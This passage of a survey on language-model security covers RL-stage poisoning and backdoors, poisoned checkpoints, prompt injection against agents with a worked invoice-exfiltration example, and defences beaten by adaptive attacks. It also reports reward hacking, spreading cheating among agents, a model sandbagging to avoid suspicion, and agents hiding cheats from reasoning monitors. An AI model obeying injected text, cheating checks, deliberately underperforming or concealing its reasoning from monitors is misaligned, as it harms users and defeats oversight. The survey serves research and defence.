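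As with the bandit attacks described earlier, the attacker only needs to tamper a little because the learner's choices change the data it trains on. Each call to the server also sends the attacker a training prompt, which may be confidential, and lets the attacker choose what the model reads next.

Lai and colleagues also tested a version in which the model learned to contact the server only when the prompt contained a stock phrase common in public training sets. The rate rose to about 30% for Qwen3-8B and 73% for Haiku when the phrase was present, compared with zero and about 7% when it was absent. On Qwen3-8B, 30 to 45 poisoned examples were enough for this version, compared with about 3,000 for the version without a trigger. On Haiku, nine were enough.

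The attacker can use the server to teach the model other things. GRPO gives a whole response one score, so training reinforces everything in a successful response, including parts that didn't contribute to the reward. When the server added a recommendation for the 3D printer brand Bambu Lab to its correct answers, Qwen3-8B copied it. On 103 held-out questions about printers, mentions of Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68%, while mentions of Creality, previously the brand the model mentioned most, fell from 64% to 21%.

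In another experiment, the server added examples of code with a security flaw. Among the answers Qwen3-8B wrote to held-out programming questions without the server's help, the share containing the flaw rose from 6% to 72%. The share stayed at 2% for a model trained without the poisoned examples. The attack was weaker on a third model, Nemotron-3-Nano, where the share rose from 12% to at most 22%.

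Haiku refused to copy the brand recommendation and described it as an apparent attempt to make the model advertise a product. But it still sent questions to the server, because its safety training gave it no obvious reason to refuse.

The attack requires the model to have internet access during training and the server to stay online throughout. In these experiments, the server also had the correct answer to every question, including the held-out ones. This setup was meant to isolate the mechanism, but a real attacker would probably do less well. Lai and colleagues say the attack would be hard to carry out in practice.

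The attack also requires the model to have a strong enough habit before reinforcement learning begins. A Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned on data with a lower share of poisoned examples (2%) did not develop the habit even after 600 steps of GRPO. The paper elsewhere gives the poisoned share as under 1% in all its experiments, which conflicts with the 2% figure, so it is unclear how much poison is needed.

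The same mechanism could weaken other backdoors. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to amplify a planted behaviour only if it earns more reward than the alternatives, and to suppress it if it earns less. They contrast this with a 2026 attack by Pallakonda and colleagues, who also poisoned fine-tuning and then used GRPO, but designed the reward themselves to hide a backdoor that was already strong.

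### Numbers and shares of poisoned examples

Researchers used to measure poisoning mainly as a share of the training data. Anthropic argues that this is unrealistic for pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, because larger models train on more data, and a fixed percentage would soon require more poison than any attacker could supply. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in each model, regardless of the amount of clean data.

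Guo and colleagues also report that 200 poisoned prompts are enough to backdoor a model trained with RLVR, regardless of dataset size, although their largest dataset was less than twice the size of their smallest. They also trained models on the 200 poisoned prompts alone. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the backdoor was stronger when clean data were included, but never by more than four percentage points.

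Poisoning the 5% needed for Rando and Tramèr's attack is much harder. Their backdoor had to persist through two stages of training and work for any kind of harmful request, which may partly explain the difference.

In supervised fine-tuning, adding clean data can make poisoning work. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for prompts from a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

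Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine a task (continuing a list of numbers) with a trigger (the name). A model trained only on these examples has no way to tell which of the two goes with German, and mostly attributes it to the task. The clean examples contain the task without any link to German, so the model attributes German to the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that the trigger brings out in ordinary conversation is

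L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. Training also penalises changes to the original model. In the formula, this penalty has the same effect as adding examples that don't show the trait, *a* of them with only the task and *c* with only the trigger.

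When a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones has no effect. The constants were chosen for illustration, so the close match between 0.76 and the measured 72% is not a test of the model.

A second experiment used examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The poisoned examples included an instruction to do whatever would pass the grading script. Clarke and colleagues then asked the trained model unrelated questions with the same instruction. After training only on poisoned examples, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate was 15.7%. Replacing the clean examples with mathematics problems removed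 the increase.

An auditor who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on only that dataset could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. However, the evidence comes from small models and supervised fine-tuning, and Guo and colleagues' results show at most a slight effect of this kind in RLVR.

### Poisoned checkpoints and datasets

Many developers start from a model or dataset that someone else released, which may already be poisoned. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft account of attacks on this supply chain, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

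Later training may not remove a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3 models from scratch with poison in 0.1% of the pretraining text, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. When the trigger appeared, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The attack worked better on larger models and sometimes succeeded with only 0.0005% of the text poisoned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier Anthropic work in which several kinds of safety training also failed to remove backdoors.

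An attacker can also design a checkpoint to turn harmful when its new owner trains it further. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) built checkpoints that behaved safely on release but took harmful actions after supervised fine-tuning on harmless data. The attacker simulates the owner's fine-tuning in advance and adjusts the weights so that the harmful behaviour appears only after the real fine-tuning. One checkpoint could contain several such behaviours, and the same fine-tuning activated all of them.

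The defence relies on the checkpoint having to look safe when the attacker releases it. Before fine-tuning, the owner records how the model responds to a set of harmful requests. At each training step, the defence estimates the effect of the next update and penalises the update if it would make those safe responses less likely or make the model refuse harmless versions of the requests. The defence reduced the highest rate of harmful actions by agents from 93.9% to 14.2%.

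This defence protects a model's responses to harmful requests, so it might not stop the attack that Lai and colleagues describe, in which models learned to send ordinary exam questions to a server.

### What audits and filters caught

Lai and colleagues tested whether existing tools would detect those calls. They ran Llama Guard 3, a model that flags harmful content, on 409 responses from Haiku's training run. It flagged 13, but none of these was a call to the server, because sending someone a mathematics question isn't harmful content.

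Lai and colleagues also asked a Claude Haiku model to audit a sample of the training responses, and improved its instructions over several rounds. The best version flagged 22 responses, only one of which was a true positive. They call this a generic auditor and suggest that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably do better. But the auditor's instructions already listed requests to outside servers as suspicious, so better instructions may not be enough.

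Checking a record of network connections could be more reliable than asking a model to read transcripts. The attack in these experiments depended on repeated requests to an address the developer had not approved, so blocking unapproved addresses would have stopped it. Lai and colleagues mention that Alibaba's ROME agent opened an unauthorised connection during reinforcement learning with no attacker involved. Firewall alerts revealed the connection after the monitoring of the training run had missed it.

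Classifier defences against backdoors, such as Neural Cleanse, STRIP and activation clustering, don't carry over naturally to models that write text, according to Lai and colleagues. Inspecting the weights may work if the attacker edited them directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and reports that AI agents built on frontier models can find the edits. A backdoor learned from poisoned data may leave no such isolated change, because ordinary training adjusts many weights.

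## How are language agents attacked through their environment after training?

An attacker can take control of a language agent by planting instructions in something it will read, such as an email, a web page or a code repository. This is called *prompt injection*, and it is an attack on the agent's observations. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, its training or the computer it runs on.

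A language agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to search the web, send email or run code. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the agent's input at step t as a context:

H_t = (s, u, a₁, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

A language agent chooses each action based on a context that contains the developer's instructions, the user's task, the agent's earlier actions and the outputs of its tools. The attacker can change only some of the tool outputs. Because the context keeps growing, one altered output stays in the input to every later decision. A typical Atari agent, by contrast, sees only the last four frames, so an attacker has to keep altering new ones.

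### Compared with an adversarial example

| | Adversarial example against a game-playing policy | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Within a small budget ε | No limit |
| Appearance | Usually faint noise | Readable text, often a plausible request |
| Access the attacker needs | Usually the link between sensor and policy | Any place the agent will read |
| How the attacker finds it | Mostly gradients or a trained adversary | Writing by hand, automated search or reinforcement learning |
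| Possible harm | A bad move | Anything the agent's tools allow |

Much of the earlier theory does not apply because these attacks have no size limit. Smoothness penalties and certificates depend on the assumption that a policy should behave the same way for every observation close to the true one. This assumption fails for text, where changing one word of an email from "Monday" to "Tuesday" should change what an assistant puts in the calendar. The defender therefore cannot rely on the size of a change and has to decide which content may influence the agent.

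Gradients are also less useful against language agents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple gradient-based programs break image defences far more effectively than people can, but are unreliable on text, where a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects.

### From planted text to a changed environment

Suppose an employee asks an agent to read the week's email and summarise the invoices.

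1. The attacker sends the employee an invoice. One passage presents forwarding the customer list as a routine part of processing it.
2. The agent opens the inbox, and the mail tool returns the attacker's message along with the others.
3. The agent treats the passage as part of its task and emails the customer list to an outside address.
4. The mail tool reports that the message was sent, and this report becomes the agent's next observation.
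5. The agent finishes the summary and gives it to the employee.

The employee gets the summary and may notice nothing wrong. He et al. point out that an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so a high task completion rate doesn't show that an agent is safe.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack on a deployed agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red, a model trained to find prompt injections, developed its attacks on a simulated copy of the agent and then used them on the real one, much as an attacker transfers adversarial examples from a substitute model. The attacks made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

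An injection can also spread between agents. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's testers found injections that, in simulated environments, made agents copy the injected text into email replies, files and Slack posts. Other agents may then read those copies.

### Models that take no actions

Prompt injection doesn't require a feedback loop. Nasr and colleagues attacked a defended model that read a text and gave a single answer. The user asked whether the text was positive or negative, but the attacker's added text made the model judge whether it was spam instead. In tests of this attack and its reverse, the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

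Language agents can be attacked through their environment because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that delimiters and labels can mark which is which but don't create a hard boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no defense can prevent every such attack in models that represent instructions and data in the same way without an enforced separation. Such a model can't reliably recover where a piece of text came from, and no finite amount of training can cover every way of rephrasing an instruction. The theorem doesn't establish how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't rule out enforcing the separation.

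The goal of a defense is hard to define. A rule against following any instructions found in data would be too strict, because a user may want an agent to follow an installation guide. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a better policy would identify new instructions in the data and then decide whether to follow them.

An attack has worse consequences when the model acts in a loop with its environment. If the agent has tools, a wrong answer can result in a payment or a deleted file. The agent's actions also determine what it reads next, so one page planted by an attacker can send it to another.

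### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An attacker can usually try more than once. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63%.

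Later models have improved most against *direct* injection, in which the user types the hostile instructions. In August 2026, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of *indirect* attacks, which arrive through a tool (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). Cross's October figure for GPT-6 Sol implies a failure rate of 2.87% on indirect injection, but the tests may differ, so this is weak evidence of improvement. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect attacks. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

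### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. They chose and tuned an attack for each one and gave the attacker plenty of computing power. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones, and the reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the table covers eight of them.

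| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses delimiters to separate trusted and outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer responses that follow the user | 96% |
| PromptGuard, Protect AI Detector, Model Armor | Flag suspicious text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
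| PIGuard | Also a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a harmless request and flags any tool calls it repeats | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks. MELON runs the agent twice and assumes that an injection will cause the same tool call both times, so the attacker wrote injections that took effect only in the real run. Injections are hard to detect because many successful ones look like ordinary business messages. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares recognising them to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

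People were still the best attackers in 2025. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the more than 500 entrants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. By July 2026, GPT-Red had outperformed human attackers in one comparison, breaking GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson from image classifiers that the Go experiments suggest. Training on a fixed set of attacks protects poorly against new ones, while training on attacks optimised during the process can give robustness, at least to attacks of the same kind. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *GPT-Red*. They trained GPT-Red against a varied population of defender models that were learning at the same time, then used it to help train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of direct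 attack that worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When a larger set of attacks doesn't help

Finding more attacks to train on doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. He et al. compared two attack generators trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith found successful injections for 69% of 560 practice tasks, 7,132 in total, while RL-Hammer found them for 33%, 4,282 in total.

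He and colleagues then trained agents on each collection and tested them against three new attacks, two of which could adapt over about 250 attempts. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack worked best. The last column is for their own generator, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model and type of training | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE-Red's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20% |
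| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25% | 27.5% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15% | 20% | 5% |

PISmith's larger collections gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. But each test had only 40 tasks, so outside the first row the two differ by one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B on these tasks. The results suggest that a larger collection may not help, but they are weaker evidence that it does harm. PIPETTE-Red's collections were the largest and gave the best protection.

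He and colleagues attribute this to the generator finding one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and repeatedly rewording it. Both older generators have safeguards to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer satisfied its safeguard by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text, which is a form of reward hacking.

PIPETTE-Red uses a language model to describe how each successful injection works, and breaks the descriptions down into a list of basic techniques. It then adds a reward for novelty:

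r = success × (1 − E)

Success is 1 or 0, and E measures from 0 to 1 how fully the known techniques explain the injection. An injection that only rewords a known technique therefore gets almost nothing extra.

The agent must also keep working. Refusing is often the right response to a harmful request from a user, but an agent that finds an injection in an email should ignore it and still use the rest of the email. Supervised training on the two older collections gave Llama low hijacking rates but cut the share of clean tasks it completed from 40% to about 16%.

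Because one reward for the whole run doesn't show which step went wrong, PIPETTE also scores each word the agent writes. During training, the developer knows where the injection is and can calculate the probability that the agent would write that word if told to ignore the injection, and the probability if told to obey it. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Agents trained with the full method completed about as many clean tasks as before, and adaptive attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks across three models.

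That figure may be optimistic. The attacks relied on models with only 4 billion parameters and hijacked an agent trained with Meta-SecAlign in at most 12.5% of cases, while Nasr and colleagues achieved 96% in their own tests of that defence.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a defence from 2025, relies less on the model's judgement. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads outside text but can't call tools. This partly breaks the feedback loop, because observations can no longer add steps to the plan. As with the policies in the three-state example that ignored their observations, the agent becomes harder to mislead but less able to respond to new information.

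In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, CaMeL cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33% to 1.7%. With CaMeL, the agent completed 37% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 44% with no defence and 58% with PIPETTE. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL for teams of agents that stopped every attack in one benchmark. On another benchmark, its task success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than when each agent had its own safeguards.

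### Poisoned code and memory

A poisoned code repository can harm a user even if the agent never mistakes data for instructions. Yang, Hou and colleagues' *Trojan Horse* (2026) describes an automated system that hides malicious code in a part of the repository the agent is likely to run during normal work. If the agent spots the code, the system uses the agent's own reasoning to improve the disguise and tries again. Overall success rates ranged from 65% to 75% across four commercial coding agents. The paper also tests 12 models on a new benchmark of 384 poisoned repositories. Separating instructions from data would not be enough to stop this attack, because the agent runs the code without recognising that it is dangerous.

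An attack can persist from one task to the next through an agent's memory, even if the model's weights don't change. Many agents save notes on past tasks and retrieve them later, so text written during one task can become part of the agent's observation in another. An outside attacker can exploit this by getting the agent to store an injection. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports vulnerabilities in ChatGPT that let attacks persist and expose private information from users' memories and chat histories.

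The attacker can also be the model's supplier. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning*, fine-tuned a model to hide markers in its otherwise normal responses. The agent's memory system stored text containing these markers. Once the agent had retrieved enough of them, they triggered a backdoor that switched the model to the behaviour the attacker had chosen. Its rate of harmful behaviour rose from below 5% to around 90%, while its ability to improve through memory was not substantially worse.

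The backdoors described earlier need a trigger from the environment, but this model produces its own, so the attacker doesn't have to contact the agent after releasing the model. A tester would have to let the agent complete enough tasks to fill its memory before testing it, because tests with an empty memory would not reveal the problem.

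## Does the feedback loop cause harm without an attacker?

The feedback loop can cause harm without an attacker because training can find flaws in a reward even when nobody is looking for them. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it earns a high reward, even if the reward was a mistake. Reward hacking is therefore similar to an adversarial example, except that training, not an attacker, finds the flaw.

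*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a case in which language models had to work out the logical rule behind labelled examples. An automatic checker tested only whether the answer gave each example the right label. Models trained with RLVR stopped looking for rules and listed the labels instead. For example, instead of giving the rule "even numbers are a yes", a model could answer "2 yes, 3 no, 4 yes".

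### Training as a search for errors

An attacker looks for a small change δ that raises a classifier's loss J. RLHF looks for a policy π that raises the reward model's score R̂ without moving too far from the starting model π₀:

- adversarial example: maximise J(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- RLHF: maximise the average of R̂(x,y) subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K

The KL divergence takes the place of the perturbation budget, although developers usually subtract a penalty for it instead of setting a hard limit. Training uses the reward model's scores but not its gradients, so it resembles a black-box attack.

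The attacker wants an error, whereas RLHF raises the score by any available means, including writing better answers. Reward hacking also changes the policy's weights, so the model can use the same exploit on new prompts.

### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much of the rise in score is real. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the "gold" score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies using either PPO or *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

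The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, fit the gold score well. Their constants, α and β, differ between the two methods.

| Method | Gold score | Peak | Back to the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | At twice the peak's d |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | At 2.7 times the peak's d |

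Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. When the proxy score rises, the gold score then rises half as much on average, rather than falling. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to optimisation moving the answers away from those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

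Larger reward models were more robust. More data generally helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise more than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that, like DPO, train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues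 found no explicit formula for the effect of dataset size. A developer would need one to decide how many comparisons to pay for.

### How a shortcut becomes common

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing how training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. The aim is to identify which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause.

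A much simpler model shows how such pressure works. Suppose training continuously reweights responses in favour of those with higher rewards, and a share p of responses has some trait. That share then changes at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the average reward of responses with the trait and r₀ the average of those without it.

The factor p makes a rare trait spread slowly at first. If a shortcut starts in one response in 1,000 and its odds grow by 5% with each update, it reaches 1% of responses after about 47 updates, half after 142 and 99% after 236. The habit that Lai and colleagues had planted beforehand spread in much the same way during reinforcement learning.

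The difference r₁ − r₀ measures association, not causation, so the brand recommendation in Lai and colleagues' experiment could spread along with the correct answers.

### What else a flawed reward teaches

Learning to cheat on one kind of task can change a model's behaviour on others. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect from reward hacking in the company's production training environments. Anthropic says that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also made it broadly misaligned, for example by sabotaging safety research. Its explanation is that later training refines a human-like character the model learned from text. On this view, rewarding cheating would favour a character that cheats, along with that character's other habits.

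The effect also occurs outside Anthropic's models and training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a follow-up with mixed results, in which an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters was among the most misaligned.

One mitigation is *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the cheat is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but doing so no longer requires disobeying anyone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations. The experiment by Clarke and colleagues described earlier suggests one way this could happen, since their model misbehaved more when an unrelated question came with the instruction to do whatever would pass the grading script.

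Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, were mainly studying *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

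One experiment used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if they said it rewarded honesty. A late checkpoint did so 87% and 9% of the time. By then, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader would reward honesty. In another experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack made it much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. The average shift in its behaviour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

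The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. *Physics of RL* suggests a possible reason with a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking is more likely to prevail when the training tasks are more diverse, presumably because a trick specific to one task is useless in the others. It is unknown whether task diversity explains the difference between o3 and Olmo.

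### Cheating that spreads without training

Cheating can also spread through what agents read, even while every model's weights stay fixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

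GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
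| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Some agents cheated even when no one had planted a first cheat. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated.

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission or because it shows them how to pass the test. The evidence supports both explanations. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat.

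Susceptibility varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Opus model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the test, the share reached only 12%. The cheating didn't carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a separate test within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

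### Defences borrowed from classifiers

The closest equivalent to adversarial training is to collect new human labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve but did not test it. If a policy travels a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

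Four stages would then raise the peak gold score to four times its single-stage value. This assumes that α and β stay the same each time, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down if the stages become too short. They left more robust reward models to future work.

A KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, was less promising. In their experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early and did not improve the score at any given distance, though they warned that this could depend on the training settings.

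Developers can also try to detect cheating. Vaid recounts a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor caught reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning. Once the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, strongly optimised agents kept cheating but hid it in their written reasoning, much as adaptive attackers learn to evade a detector. In Vaid's own experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, and the one they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. An accurate detector can therefore fail to stop cheating from spreading if other agents can still read the rejected code.

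Repairing the checker removes the flaw itself. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checker, and one checker designed to be secure. One flawed checker computes the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the submitted code, so the code can change the inputs to ones with known answers. After fine-tuning, models from the GPT-OSS family used exploits outside their training set more often, even when nobody asked them to cheat. Fixing only the flaws that a model has already exploited may therefore not be enough.

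### Safety or security?

One view is that none of this is a security problem, because security requires an adversary. An adversary has a goal, some level of access and a budget, but nobody chooses the worst case when a reward is merely flawed. Developers can sample the policy's responses to estimate how often it exploits the flaw, and a repair that halves that rate usually halves the harm. Fixing half of the vulnerabilities may achieve nothing against an attacker who needs only one.

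It is less clear whether there is an attacker when the model itself works around its overseers. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. No outsider was involved, but a defender would need much the same precautions as against a dishonest contractor.

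The other view is that an unintended shortcut is a vulnerability no matter who finds it first. The flawed checker in EleutherAI's testbed is an ordinary software bug that anyone able to submit code to it can exploit. Attackers can also plant shortcuts, as Lai and colleagues did with a server that supplied correct answers. Vaid's networks show how far one planted cheater's influence can spread.

The second view is more useful for deciding what to repair, because an attacker can make a rare accident common. Suppose a policy would use a shortcut once in a billion responses. A training run of 10 million responses has only a 1% chance of producing it. If an attacker adds enough examples to the training data to raise the rate to one in 10,000, the same run produces it about 1,000 times, even before training reinforces it. A developer might reasonably ignore the original risk, but only if outsiders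 cannot contribute to the training data.
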